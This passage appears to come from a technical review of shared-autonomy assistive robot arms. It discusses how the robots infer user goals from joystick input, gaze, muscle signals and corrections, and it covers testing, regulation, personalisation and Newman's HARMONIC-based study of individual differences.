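Twenty people tried this in simulation. Halfway through each attempt, the researchers asked them which of two goals the robot had inferred. They were right 54% of the time with ordinary assistance, barely better than guessing, and 96% of the time with a moderate weight on clarity. In a test with a real arm and two boxes 8 centimetres apart, 15 people put in 27% less effort, although each reach took 12% longer. Liu, Li and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, and they warn that clear, forceful movement could then make the mistake harder to override.

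A display also changes what the robot can learn from the user. In experiments by Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, 25 people online and 10 in person gave less input when they could see the probability the robot assigned to each goal. Hoegerman and colleagues model this by reducing the cost of effort when the robot is wrong. If the display gives the person's goal a probability p, a push of size 1 straight towards it costs

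−1 + p

where the −1 is the progress made and p is the price of the effort. Letting go costs 0. Without a display the price of effort is always 1, so pushing and letting go cost the same whatever the goal, and letting go tells the robot nothing.

Suppose the display shows 90% for the fork and 10% for the spoon, and both lie in the same direction. Someone who wants the fork gains only 0.1 by pushing, while someone who wants the spoon gains 0.9. If people choose noisily, with the noise parameter β set at 3, the person who wants the fork lets go 43% of the time and the person who wants the spoon lets go 6% of the time. By Bayes' rule, if the user lets go, the probability of the fork rises from 90% to 98%.

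This partly answers the question Jonnavittula and Losey left open of what to conclude when a user stops steering. In a second study by Hoegerman and colleagues, a robot that combined the display with the revised learning rule did better than one with only the display or only learning. But the rule assumes that anyone who sees a mistake can respond to it, so a user who lets go out of exhaustion will still look satisfied.

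These displays show the goal the robot has currently inferred, but not how its model of the user has changed since last week. A robot with a fixed policy can display its inferred goal just as well, as the one in Belsare and colleagues' study did. To make up for overnight changes, a robot would need to tell its user something like "I now put bowls on the bottom shelf because you moved them there on Tuesday". How well people would follow that kind of message, as opposed to a box around a cup, is an open question.

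### Testing before release

With a fixed policy, the manufacturer can test exactly what it sells. Suppose it runs 3,000 trials without a dangerous failure. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the manufacturer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. Once the robot updates itself, it no longer runs the policy that the manufacturer tested. After a month, robots in 1,000 homes may be running 1,000 different untested policies.

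The manufacturer can respond by testing the learning procedure instead of its results. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* used a robot's results with one set of people to derive probabilistic limits on how well it would do with new users. Such limits hold only if the new users resemble the ones in the test. Fixed policies have a similar weakness, because the kitchen can still change after the policy is fixed. When Zhou and colleagues moved an object in simulation 15 centimetres or more from its usual place, the model's success rate fell to 22.9%, although it had done well when the object stayed near its original position.

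The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027, allows machines with "self-evolving behaviour" under specific rules. The manufacturer must assess foreseeable hazards from the way the machine is meant to evolve after sale. The control system has to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. If a self-evolving machine-learning component performs a safety function, an independent body must assess it. This requirement favours designs in which the safety functions do not learn. A robot that learns where the cups go, while separate fixed software limits its speed and force, should be easier to approve than one that learns how much force it may use.

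The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows makers of medical devices to get changes approved in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under its guidance for devices that use AI, finalised in December 2024, a plan should describe each change, explain how it will be developed and tested, and assess its benefits and risks. A plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between patients, but the FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A plan to adjust the blending weight between 0.2 and 0.7 might meet that standard, but a plan to learn whatever the user wants probably would not. The argument from testing is therefore much stronger against open-ended learning than against a robot that adjusts a few settings within tested limits.

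### Letting users adjust the robot themselves

If only a few settings may change, the user could change them directly. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) reports a test of this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Participants steered an arm to objects on a table and asked aloud for "more" help or "a little less". An operator adjusted three numbers in response: the confidence at which the robot began to help, the confidence at which its help reached a maximum, and the maximum itself.

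For example, suppose help begins at a confidence of 0.3 and rises steadily to a maximum blending weight of 0.7 at a confidence of 0.8. At a confidence of 0.55 the robot is halfway up the slope, so b is 0.35. In the study's scheme, a first request for "a little less" would lower the maximum to 0.65 and move the top of the slope to 0.85. At the same confidence, b would then be 0.30. If someone asked for more help and then immediately for less, the scheme halved the step size to stop the setting from swinging back and forth.

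Everyone found a setting they were happy with, after 10 minutes on average and 15 at most. But in 7 of the 34 rounds of adjustment, people were clearly slower with their chosen setting than with the maximum help they had already tried, and in 14 they had to switch joystick modes more often. On their second task, the uninjured participants reduced the robot's help even though their performance suffered, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it. A robot that learned to minimise task time would have given some of these people more help than they wanted.

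With help at the minimum or maximum preset, the people with injuries were significantly slower than the others. With their own settings, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.096). This is encouraging, but with only four injured people, the result does not show that the gap had closed.

People may refuse help partly because it makes them feel less responsible for what the arm does. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) reports a study of 24 people who used a robot arm to grasp objects. Their sense of agency, or feeling of being in control of the outcome, fell as the robot did more of the work. The person eating should decide how much of that feeling to give up for a faster meal, and task times don't show what they would choose.

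Users can also tell the robot how to interpret the joystick. In *Learning Latent Actions to Control Assistive Robots*, Losey, Jeon and colleagues (2021) trained a robot on recorded movements so that a two-axis joystick could control useful motions, such as stabbing or cutting a piece of tofu, without mode switching. One person may expect a push to the right to stab the tofu, while another expects it to cut, so the robot asks each user what they would expect and learns a mapping to match. To limit the number of questions, it uses assumptions about what people generally expect of controls. They tested the approach in four studies with non-disabled people. Two disabled adults who regularly use assistive devices to eat then tried the learned motions, and they were faster and more accurate than with a conventional joystick mapping.

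A robot that asks a user once about the joystick may avoid days of misreading their pushes, but the answer will go out of date if their hand control changes. Gopinath and colleagues make a similar point about levels of help, since a user may deteriorate with a progressive disease or improve with rehabilitation.

Preferences about how to do a task are harder to put on a dial, and people may find it easier to describe them. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked 10 adults with partial or complete paralysis to watch videos of a robot preparing a meal. The participants gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each person did this in three ways:

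| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Comments in their own words | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Choosing between pairs of options | 30 min (cut-off) | About 41 of 153 pairs |

At that pace, the full set of pairs would have taken nearly two hours. People found the comments much less tiring than the pairs. They also rated the comments as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, although commenting took two minutes longer.

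A large language model inferred the need behind each comment, using a framework from occupational therapy, and then wrote rules in the form of a decision tree for each setting. For example, a person who felt unsafe when the robot came close might get a rule that increased its distance whenever it approached their side. The software generated ten sets of rules, and a second language model selected the one with the fewest structural faults. Two experts checked all 42 preferences the first model had inferred and found that the rules satisfied every one. Participants generally approved of their own rules, and three occupational therapists judged the rules safe and said they matched what people had asked for.

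This weakens part of Newman's case against asking people in advance. A short conversation avoids the burden of a long series of comparisons, which Newman rightly criticises. People also comment on a robot they can see at work, even if only on video, so they do not have to imagine it. But a household has far more preferences than three settings for one task can cover. Shankar and colleagues did not run the resulting rules on a robot or compare them with rules from the questionnaire, and they tested only people who could speak or type.

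Telling the robot is very efficient when the preference is easy to state. In the cup example, a user who says "cups on the bottom shelf" at the start, and speaks up again when they change their mind, avoids even the one or two errors that a learning robot needs to learn the preference. A language model can follow such an instruction, or a few examples in its prompt, without retraining. Learning from behaviour is more useful when people cannot easily put a preference into words, or have too many preferences to list.

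It may also help people who do not yet know what they want. *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026) followed blind people who used a navigation robot in a museum over repeated sessions. They often revised their first opinions. One participant initially refused to let the robot ask people to move out of the way, but later found that it did this better. A robot that treated answers from a first-day questionnaire as permanent would have kept following the refusal.

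Users can change a setting when they change their mind, if they remember it exists and can reach it easily. The therapists in Shankar and colleagues' study noticed that the rules did not adjust as users became more comfortable with the robot. It would keep announcing its movements as often as on the first day unless the user asked it to stop. A learning robot might reduce the announcements by itself, if it interpreted the user's silence correctly.

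## What gaze, hand control and corrections reveal about intent

To learn from its user's behaviour, a robot needs a model of how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates a goal. Two pushes of the joystick raised the estimated probability that the user wanted the cup from 0.5 to 0.845 only because the model assumed that people steer towards what they want. Interpreting gaze, muscle activity, facial expressions and corrections requires similar assumptions, and how well they hold varies from person to person and from day to day.

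### Joystick input

The joystick records which way the user wants the arm to move right now. It needs no extra equipment, and its input tends to become informative about the goal just when the robot needs to know it. *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) illustrates this with a robot on a flat surface and two targets off to the right, one higher than the other. At first the best move is to the right for either target, so the user's push doesn't reveal the goal, but the robot doesn't need to know it yet. Close to the targets the best moves differ, and the user pushes in a different direction for each.

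They prove a general version of this for users who steer noisily but sensibly. The regret of a move is how much worse it is than the best one. R_min and R_max are the smallest and largest regret among the wrong moves, and n is the number of moves available. Once wrong moves are costly enough, the robot's expected regret is at most

R_max / (1 + e^(R_min) / (n − 1))

With five possible moves, four of them wrong and equally bad, a regret of 5 gives a limit of 0.13 and a regret of 10 gives 0.002. A larger regret makes each mistake worse, but it also makes the user so much less likely to push the wrong way that the expected loss shrinks.

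The proof does not hold when the user cannot make the best move, as is normal with a two-axis joystick that has several modes. For example, the arm might have to move forwards and left and turn its wrist one way to reach one cup, but move forwards and right and turn its wrist the other way to reach another. A user who starts by driving forwards is doing the best they can in that mode. The robot could already be moving sideways and turning the wrist, but the joystick signal does not indicate which way.

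In *Eye-Hand Behavior in Human-Robot Shared Manipulation*, Aronson, Santini and colleagues (2018) had 24 able-bodied people use a joystick to steer a robot arm's fork above one of three pieces of food. Participants nearly always pushed the stick along one axis, although a diagonal push would have moved the arm in two directions at once. A robot that interprets each push as an attempt at the shortest path will give too much weight to objects that lie straight ahead or directly to one side.

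The robot's help also changed how people steered. When they steered alone, they spread their input fairly evenly over all six directions of movement and rotation. With shared autonomy they mostly used the two horizontal ones, because the robot handled much of the rest. A model of someone's steering built from unaided practice may therefore fit badly once the robot starts helping.

### Where people look

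People who use their own hands usually look at an object before they touch it. *Towards Intention Prediction for Handheld Robots* (2018) cites a finding by Land and colleagues that the look often comes about 0.6 seconds before the hand. A review, *Gaze-based intention estimation*, puts the lead at 0.5 to 1 second. People look first because they need information about the object to plan a grasp. According to the review, they mostly look at things that matter to the task, and rarely at their own hand.

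The eyes lead the hand only briefly before moving on. *MoGaze* (2020) tested a simple rule that predicts people will pick up whatever is nearest their line of sight. The rule did better than models that combined gaze with body position, but its accuracy peaked about half a second before the grasp, when people had already planned the movement and were starting to look at other objects. A robot that relied only on the latest glance would therefore predict less accurately as the hand reached the object.

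Gaze leads the hand by less time when a task is harder or the person is under a heavier mental load. In *Effect of terminal accuracy requirements on temporal gaze-hand coordination*, a pointing experiment with 12 people, the lead shrank steadily as the task became harder and almost vanished at the hardest level. *Cognitive load affects gaze dynamics during real-world tasks* measured the lead while people made tea and found that it averaged 0.18 seconds under a light mental load and 0.08 seconds under a heavy one.

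A robot arm takes much longer than a hand to reach an object, so an early glance at the target could tell the robot what the user wants many seconds in advance. But people operating an arm also look at different things than people reaching by hand. Aronson and colleagues found that people glanced at their chosen piece of food before first moving the arm in 76% of trials. Before later individual movements, they did so in only about one in seven of the one-second windows that the researchers checked. While moving the fork horizontally, people often looked back and forth between it and the food. They did this less while rotating the fork, and one participant whose trial the paper describes in detail looked only at the robot during rotation, presumably to check that its parts would not collide.

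When users look at the robot, their gaze gives little information about their goal. When they look at an object, it may be the target or something they are trying not to knock over.

### Testing gaze on a shared arm

The idea of using these looks in shared autonomy goes back to Admoni and Srinivasa's *Predicting user intent through eye gaze for shared autonomy* (2016). They proposed adding gaze to the POMDP framework that handles the joystick, as another observation for updating the robot's probabilities over goals. They also described a pilot system with a head-mounted eye tracker.

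Aronson and Admoni later tested the idea with a robot that responded to gaze as people steered. Because of the pandemic, their 12 participants worked from home, steering an arm in the laboratory over a video link to grasp one of two cups. A tracker followed their eyes on the laptop screen, and the robot predicted the goal from the joystick, from gaze or from both. Gaze had a good chance to help because people tended to begin with movements that suited both cups, when the arm could already have been moving sideways and turning towards the correct handle. Eight of the 12 did not notice that any version of the robot responded to their gaze, so most of the eye movements were probably natural.

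The joystick prediction grew steadily stronger during a trial. The gaze prediction usually stayed near 0.5 and then jumped almost to 1 when the person first looked at a cup. Of the 47 trials that used both signals, gaze gave a prediction within 20 seconds in 21, later in 9, and not at all in 17. The trials with an early gaze prediction were significantly shorter than those with the joystick alone and needed less steering. Across all the trials, though, adding gaze brought no improvement.

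People who looked at a cup early finished sooner, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because the researchers could not assign people to look early. Someone who looks straight at a cup may have a clearer plan and would perhaps have finished sooner anyway. The arm's movement is better evidence. As the theory predicts, after an early look the robot began helping sooner with sideways movement, which differed between the two cups, but its help with forward movement, which was the same for both, did not change.

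Predicting the goal from gaze alone worked badly. Trials took significantly longer than with joystick-based prediction, and in 33 of 95 trials people never looked at either cup in a way the system could use. Wrong predictions caused more trouble than missing ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved towards it. To steer the arm away, they had to watch that cup, which the system counted as further evidence that they wanted it. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave in and changed their goal.

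The researchers built the gaze model from HARMONIC, a set of recordings of other people doing a similar task. They tuned the detection of fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one thing) to each participant, but not the model that linked fixations to goals. Fitting that model to each participant might have prevented some of the false confidence, but it could not have helped when the person never looked at the goal.

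Another approach is to ask people to look on purpose. In *Intent at a Glance* (Tay, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the user wears smart glasses and looks at an object for at least two seconds, then optionally at a second one. Ordinary fixations typically last between a tenth and half a second, so the threshold screens out most casual glances. The software marks where the user looked on a camera image, and a pretrained vision-language model infers the task. If someone looks at a glass of milk and then at a closed microwave, the robot needs to infer that the milk goes inside and that it must open the door first.

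The best of five models, which had no training on the user, chose the right task in 94% of 30 laboratory scenes. In a more varied set of 45 scenes, it chose the right task from ten options 73% of the time. People spent less than half as much time giving instructions this way as they did using a gaze-operated panel of robot controls, but they preferred the panel because it gave them a greater sense of control.

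This is good evidence that a general model can interpret gaze when people use it as a command. But users who give commands with their eyes are less free to look around, so the robot loses the natural behaviour that Newman wants it to learn from.

### Muscle activity

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect the electrical activity of muscles, even when the limb hardly moves, so it is useful for people who cannot hold a joystick. Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, tested it for 12 days in the home of a 39-year-old man who had been paralysed for 19 years. He wore a fabric sleeve with 128 electrodes on each forearm and attempted small wrist movements, which software translated into movements of a mobile robot. He used the robot to drink from a cup, wipe his face and photograph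 his aquarium.

EMG of this kind shows which gesture the person is attempting, not which object they want. It replaces the joystick, but the robot still needs another way to identify the goal. In this system, the user named the object aloud when he wanted help lining up the arm. The software waited until at least 6 of 11 successive readings agreed, which took roughly a quarter to half a second. This smoothing cut the false command rate from 4.2% to 0.1% for the left arm and from 8.3% to 0.5% for the right.

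The system depended heavily on fitting the gestures to the man. The researchers had him attempt 23 gestures and kept five that his muscles produced reliably and distinctly. With these five, the classifier scored 90.9% on his left arm but only 76.6% on his right, so they cut the right arm's set to three, and its score rose to 98.0%. Some of the gain came from having fewer gestures to confuse. A 74-year-old man with a less severe injury took part only in the gesture tests, and the software could distinguish up to ten of his gestures. Two people are too few to show how much users vary in general, but a gesture set chosen for one of these men would clearly have been wrong for the other.

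### Faces, heartbeats and pupils

Emotional signals may help a robot judge whether the user wants help at all. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (Liang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimated people's states from face video, heart signals and arm movements as they steered a pair of robot arms. When the estimated probability of a negative state such as frustration or fatigue stayed high for a second, the robot took over one arm for part of the task.

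Thirty people took part, ten with this system's emotional trigger for help, ten with help triggered by the geometry of the task and ten with no help. Afterwards they watched recordings and labelled their own states. Positive labels (focused or happy) made up 79.2% of labels with the emotional trigger, 71.4% with the geometric one and 56.7% without help. But negative labels were also slightly more common with the emotional trigger than with the geometric one, at 11.0% against 9.0%. With only ten people in each group, differences of this size could easily be due to who happened to be in which group.

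The system identified the right state only 25.9% of the time, and a model that used the face alone was right 14.2% of the time. People were focused for most of the task, so a program that always answered "focused" would probably have done better. Some participants looked tense when concentrating, while others smiled when confused. Liang and colleagues conclude that such models need to be calibrated to each person. Their results give little reason to think that a general model can recognise frustration well enough to decide when to take over.

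Pupil size is another possible sign of effort. Aronson and colleagues found that people's pupils were larger while they used the joystick, but only by about 2.5%. Changes in light and blinking can also affect the measurement, which makes it hard to use in a home.

### Pushes and corrected placements

A robot with force sensors can detect the direction and strength of a person's push on its arm. The push usually means something about the current movement is wrong. However, it comes only after the robot has started to make the mistake, and it doesn't show whether the person objects to the goal, the path or the speed.

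Not all contact is a correction. In the home study by Yang and colleagues, a steering error made the robot's arm touch the user's torso. A robot that treated every contact as feedback would have learned from this accident. It would also have trouble scratching a shoulder or wiping a face, because those tasks require pressing against the user.

A corrected placement contains more information, because the person shows the robot where the object should have gone. It is mainly evidence of a preference, though it can also reveal that the robot mistook the task. In an example from Newman, a robot puts an object on the wrong shelf, the person moves it, and the robot learns that blue objects go on the bottom shelf. But if the object was a blue mug that the person uses every day, the correction also fits a rule about mugs or about things in daily use. Only the colour rule would put a rarely used blue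 bowl on the bottom shelf. A robot that considers the three rules equally likely needs further corrections, or prior knowledge of how people usually sort their dishes, to choose between them.

### Adding a second signal to the estimate

Bayes' rule treats a glance in the same way as another push of the joystick. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability of the cup divided by that of the bowl. After one push the cup has a probability of 0.70, so the odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Suppose the person then looks at the cup. If they look there first 80% of the time when they want the cup and 20% of the time when they want the bowl, the glance is four times likelier when the cup is the goal. This number is called the likelihood ratio, and it multiplies the odds:

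2.33 × 4 = 9.33

P(cup) = 9.33 / (1 + 9.33) = 0.90

Under the simple linear blending rule, the robot's share of the motion rises from 0.40 to 0.81.

A user who scans everything on the table before reaching is as likely to look at the cup first when they want the bowl as when they want the cup, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 0.70. A robot that applies a ratio of 4 to this person arrives at 0.90 and takes about twice as much control as the evidence justifies. If they happen to look at the bowl first, the robot divides the odds by 4. The probability of the cup then drops to 0.37, and the arm starts to turn towards the bowl even though the person is still pushing towards the cup.

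Even with exact information about which objects someone uses and how they like them handled, a robot can misjudge how strongly a glance indicates intent. This is the technical reason for fitting the signal model to the person.

Fitting can start from other people's data. Suppose the robot begins as if it had already seen this user reach ten times for each object, with the usual share of first looks going to the cup: 80% when reaching for the cup and 20% when reaching for the other object. It then watches 20 real reaches for each, and half the first looks go to the cup in both cases. The estimates become (8 + 10) / 30 = 0.6 and (2 + 10) / 30 = 0.4, so the ratio falls from 4 to 1.5. A glance at the cup now raises its probability from 0.70 to 0.78. After these 40 reaches the robot is still a little overconfident, but much less than before.

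Multiplying likelihood ratios is valid only if the signals are independent once the goal is known. Aronson and Admoni made this assumption when they combined gaze with the joystick. The assumption is reasonable for a first look at a cup, but not for repeated looks at a cup that the arm is about to hit. Three such looks, each with a ratio of 4, would raise the probability that the person wants the cup from 0.5 to 0.985. If all three come from the same worry about a collision, they should count as one piece of evidence at most, and perhaps as evidence that the person does not want that cup.

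Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze only for the initial prediction and ignoring it once the joystick begins to distinguish the goals. This simple rule would prevent much of the runaway behaviour without any personal data, but it would not correct how much weight the robot gives the first glance. In their 2025 review, Farhadi and colleagues recommend combining several signals and recalibrating to each user during use.

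### Why a fitted model goes out of date

The simplest cause is that sensors move. Aronson and colleagues calibrated their head-mounted eye tracker once, at the start of each session, and discarded 64% of the trials because the gaze data were not good enough. Data quality depended on the tracker's position and on the wearer's eyelashes, eyelid shape and makeup.

If the eye tracker slips, its readings become weaker evidence of intent, even if the user behaves as before. Suppose that 30% of looks at the cup now register as looks at the bowl, and vice versa. The chance of recording a first look at the cup is then 0.62 when the person wants the cup and 0.38 when they want the bowl. The ratio of these chances has fallen from 4 to 1.6, so the robot should raise the cup's probability from 0.70 to only 0.79. If it keeps using the old ratio, it will raise the probability to 0.90.

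Muscle sensors have the same problem. In the home study, the classifier was retrained a median of twice a day, usually because the sleeve had shifted or its electrical contact with the skin had changed. The user's condition varied too. One day, after a night without sleep, he appeared to miss several prompts to make a gesture. Illness could plausibly have a similar effect, but the study was too short to measure this.

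Practice has a more lasting effect on behaviour. The same man's time to fetch a cup and drink fell by about 33 seconds a day when he steered without help. Gaze may change as well, because people who repeat a task can often finish it without looking at the target. Aronson and colleagues cite work on a screen-based task in which novices watched the cursor while experts looked ahead of it. They expected a similar change in people who became fluent with a robot arm, but did not bring participants back to check. Natividad and Yeow (2026), in *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, similarly note that users of wearable robots learn, tire and express new preferences over days and weeks.

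To refit its model, a robot needs a label for what the person wanted on each occasion. The object they ended up with can be the wrong label, since some participants in the gaze experiment took the cup they did not want because they could not stop the arm. A robot that learned from those trials would record its own mistake as the user's goal and treat its misreading of their gaze as correct. It would do better to learn from reaches in which it gave little help, or to ask the user.

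Keeping more of a user's history does not necessarily solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on data from other days before adjusting it with data from the same day. The results were mixed, and for the right hand they got worse. Training on fresh data worked well enough for daily use but took about 30 minutes a day, mostly because the man needed rests. His set of gestures stayed the same for the final seven days. For this user, the robot could usefully remember which gestures he was able to make, but it had to keep relearning the sensor signals they produced.

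## Do people differ enough to defeat a general model?

The muscle classifier in the home study had to fit one man's arms, but a study of two users cannot show whether a model built from many people would fail on a new person. Newman tested this more directly in a thesis chapter titled "Evidence that value alignment requires continual personalization". Newman trained a neural network to recognise what some people were doing as they steered a robot arm, then measured how well it recognised the same activities in someone new.

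### The HARMONIC recordings

The data came from *HARMONIC* (Newman, Aronson and colleagues, 2018), in which 24 people new to the task each used a two-axis joystick to place a robot arm's fork above one of three marshmallows on a plate. Pressing a button switched between three modes of movement, and holding it down ended the attempt. If the fork was in the right place, the arm then speared the marshmallow by itself and brought it towards the person's mouth.

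Each participant made 20 attempts, five at each of four levels of help. The robot's share of the motion, b in the blending formula, was 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At the highest level, the robot used the joystick input only to infer the goal. The 480 attempts lasted about five hours in total.

An eye tracker filmed both eyes, and a camera on the same frame filmed the scene in front of the person. The dataset also contains the joystick input, the arm's position, the robot's running estimate of the goal and video of the participants. An armband measured muscle activity, but it often failed to start, so these data cover only about a fifth of the attempts. The participants were mostly young, with 17 aged 18 to 24 and nobody over 45.

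Newman's experiment on individual differences used only gaze and joystick data from the five attempts each person made without the robot's help, so the results concern unassisted teleoperation. Aronson and colleagues found that people steer differently once a robot starts helping, and the differences between people may also be larger or smaller then.

### Eye movements and steering patterns

One of the network's two tasks was to distinguish three kinds of eye movement: fixations, in which the eyes rest on a point; saccades, in which they jump to another; and smooth pursuits, in which they track something moving. An existing algorithm supplied the labels.

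The other task was to recognise five patterns that combine gaze with steering, which Newman identified by going through the recordings:

- **Exploration:** the eyes move around a lot while the joystick is almost still, as when someone is planning the next move.
- **Pursuit:** the person steers, and their eyes follow the arm.
- **Correction:** the person steers while glancing back and forth between two places, such as the fork and a marshmallow. The name does not mean that they are undoing something the robot did.
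- **Mode switch:** the five video frames before and the five after a press of the button that changes mode.
- **Toggle:** the person taps the joystick in short bursts, and their eyes follow the fork closely.

A program found the mode switches from the button presses, but the other patterns had to be labelled by hand. Hand labels exist for ten people, two of whom Newman dropped because too much of their data was missing. The remaining eight supplied 2,931 labelled sequences, totalling roughly 27 minutes at 30 frames a second.

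Newman used a gated recurrent unit, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one frame at a time and keeps a running memory of it. In simplified form, the memory after each frame is

new memory = (1 − z) × old memory + z × candidate memory

The network uses the current frame and the old memory to calculate the candidate memory and z, a number between 0 and 1. It can therefore keep a glance from several frames ago or replace it with something more recent. A second network takes the memories from all the frames and gives a probability for each class. Newman tried gaze alone, the joystick alone and both together, with several ways of encoding the input and two sizes of memory.

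### How well the network recognised new people

In the pooled test, the network trained on some of the sequences and classified others. It had probably seen other sequences from the same people. In the second test, it trained on everyone but one person and then classified that person's sequences, and Newman repeated this for each person in turn. The accuracies were:

| | Eye movements | Gaze-and-joystick patterns |
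|---|---|---|
| People | 19 | 8 |
| Always guessing the commonest class | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| Best network, pooled test | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Average for people left out of training | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Range for people left out of training | 0.53–0.82 | 0.46–0.70 |

Accuracy on the patterns fell by about ten percentage points for new people, while accuracy on eye movements hardly changed. Newman concluded that people differ in the patterns but not in the eye movements.

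The ten-point drop in accuracy may understate the difficulty of generalising to new people. More than a fifth of the sequences were mode switches, which are easy to spot because the network's input includes the current mode. If the network got all of these right, its accuracy on the other four patterns was about 0.62 in the pooled test and 0.48 for new people.

Still, much of what the network learned carried over to new people. Its advantage over always guessing the most common pattern was 46 points in the pooled test and 35 points on new people, about three quarters as large.

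The differences probably come more from steering than from gaze. In the pooled test, the joystick alone was 0.69 accurate, almost as good as both signals together, while gaze alone reached only 0.56. Newman's published scores for the patterns all fit a test set of 303 sequences. If the set was that size, adding gaze to the joystick gained two correct answers. In a simplified simulation, the two signals did complement each other: accuracy was 0.97 with both, 0.92 with gaze alone and 0.90 with the joystick alone.

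### Other explanations for the drop

Newman cites the large variation between individuals as a reason to personalise, but individual scores varied just as widely for eye movements, where Newman found no evidence of individual differences. The spread alone therefore does not distinguish the two tasks, and the case for personalising has to rest on the fall in the average score.

That fall is probably not chance, although the sample is small. The eight people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so their average has a standard error of about 0.03, as does a pooled test on 303 sequences. Together these give the drop of 0.10 a standard error of about 0.04, which makes the drop about two and a half times its standard error. This rough calculation slightly overstates the evidence, because the pooled figure of 0.70 was the best of 20 combinations of inputs, encodings and memory sizes.

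The contrast between the tasks looks weaker on the thesis's second measure, mean average precision, which takes account of how confidently the network ranks its answers. The reported average fell from 0.70 to 0.64 for eye movements and from 0.71 to 0.62 for the patterns. However, the plain mean of the 19 eye-movement scores is 0.68, so the 0.64 either depends heavily on how Newman weighted people or is an error.

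Inconsistent labelling could also explain some of the difference. The algorithm labelled everyone's eye movements by the same rule, so the network only had to learn that rule. But whoever labelled the patterns had to judge when a glance counted as a correction or a series of taps as toggling. If those judgements varied from one person's recordings to the next, the network would do worse on new people even if everyone steered alike.

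The two networks also received gaze differently. The eye-movement network used the change in gaze from frame to frame, while the pattern network used the gaze position itself. If someone wears the tracker at a slight tilt, so that everything they look at registers a little lower in the picture, all their gaze positions shift but the changes between frames stay the same. A network that uses positions can adjust to the tilt of people in its training data, but not to a new person's. Newman tried another version of the pattern network that used changes in gaze, and it also reached 0.70 in the pooled test. The thesis gives no results for that version on new people, which would have helped show whether the difference in input matters.

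Leaving a person out also shrinks the training data, by about an eighth for the pattern data. But the pooled test seems to have held out about a tenth of the sequences, so the amount of data explains little of the drop. The number of people may matter more, since the pattern network had only seven people's steering to learn from, while the eye-movement network had 18 people.

### Whether more people would close the gap

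A gap between the two kinds of test is normal when few people take part. Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, ran both on phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing activities such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs. When they split the recordings at random, the error rate was about 2% however many people they included. When they tested on people left out of training, it was 27% with two people in the data and fell to between 7% and 9% with 30. People in the smaller groups were no more different from one another than those in the larger groups, so the higher error came from training on too few people.

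Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, disagree about what such tests show. Little argues that leaving out a person may remove a critical part of the pattern from the training data, and then no model could be expected to do well. Little also warns against reading much into estimates that vary widely over a few people. Varoquaux nonetheless agrees with Saeb and colleagues that a system meant for new people needs testing on new people. By that standard, Newman's second test was the right one.

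Little's objection is close to Newman's own point. A model built from other people's steering will serve a user badly if none of them steers as that user does. Little and Newman disagree about whether a larger sample would include people who steer similarly, and a sample of eight is too small to settle that.

A much larger test used muscle signals. *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes a wristband that uses these signals to recognise hand gestures and handwriting. Models trained on thousands of people classified more than 90% of gestures and handwritten characters correctly for people who were not in the training data, despite differences between people that seem to favour personalisation strongly. When Kaifosh and Reardon trained a separate gesture model for each of 100 people, 98% of them got better results from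 their own model than from anyone else's, and there were no obvious clusters of similar people.

A general model can therefore work for people who differ greatly, in ways that a few presets would not cover. Personal data still helped. With a handwriting model trained on 6,400 people, twenty minutes of data from the user cut the median share of misread characters by 16% in relative terms. The improvement was smaller for models trained on more people, and largest for the users whom the general model served worst. For a model trained on 200 people, one minute of data from the user helped about as much as 14,000 minutes from others.

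Nobody has comparable data for assistive arms. The largest related collection is much bigger than HARMONIC but records a different activity. *HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,500 hours of people handling objects, including 2,000 hours with muscle signals and another 500 with both muscle and brain signals. These people used their own hands, and for most of the recordings software estimated their gaze from headband video. Because gaze differs when people steer an arm, such data can be used for a model's initial training but not to test how well it would work for a new joystick user. Users of assistive arms are also relatively few, and their impairments vary, so it may be hard to find enough people similar to each user. Half an hour of data from the user may be much easier to collect than data from another thousand people.

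### From steering patterns to value alignment

Even if differences between people caused the whole drop, that would not show that value alignment requires continual personalisation. The patterns describe what someone is doing, not what they want. Recognising that a user is exploring does not reveal which marshmallow they want, or whether they mind the arm passing close to their face. The result concerns how to read a person's signals, so evidence about preferences, such as how people like a table set, has to come from other tasks.

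HARMONIC includes the positions of the marshmallows, so Newman could have tested how well a network predicts a new person's goal. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) predicted something closer to a goal in *MindEye-OmniAssist*. They trained a network on the gaze of eight volunteers to decide whether a person intends to use each object in view. A language model then infers the task from the chosen objects. For example, a kettle and a cup might mean pouring water. The full system inferred the right intention in 52 of 55 real tasks. But for part of the training data, the volunteers deliberately looked at objects to signal what they wanted, which is easier to interpret than ordinary glances.

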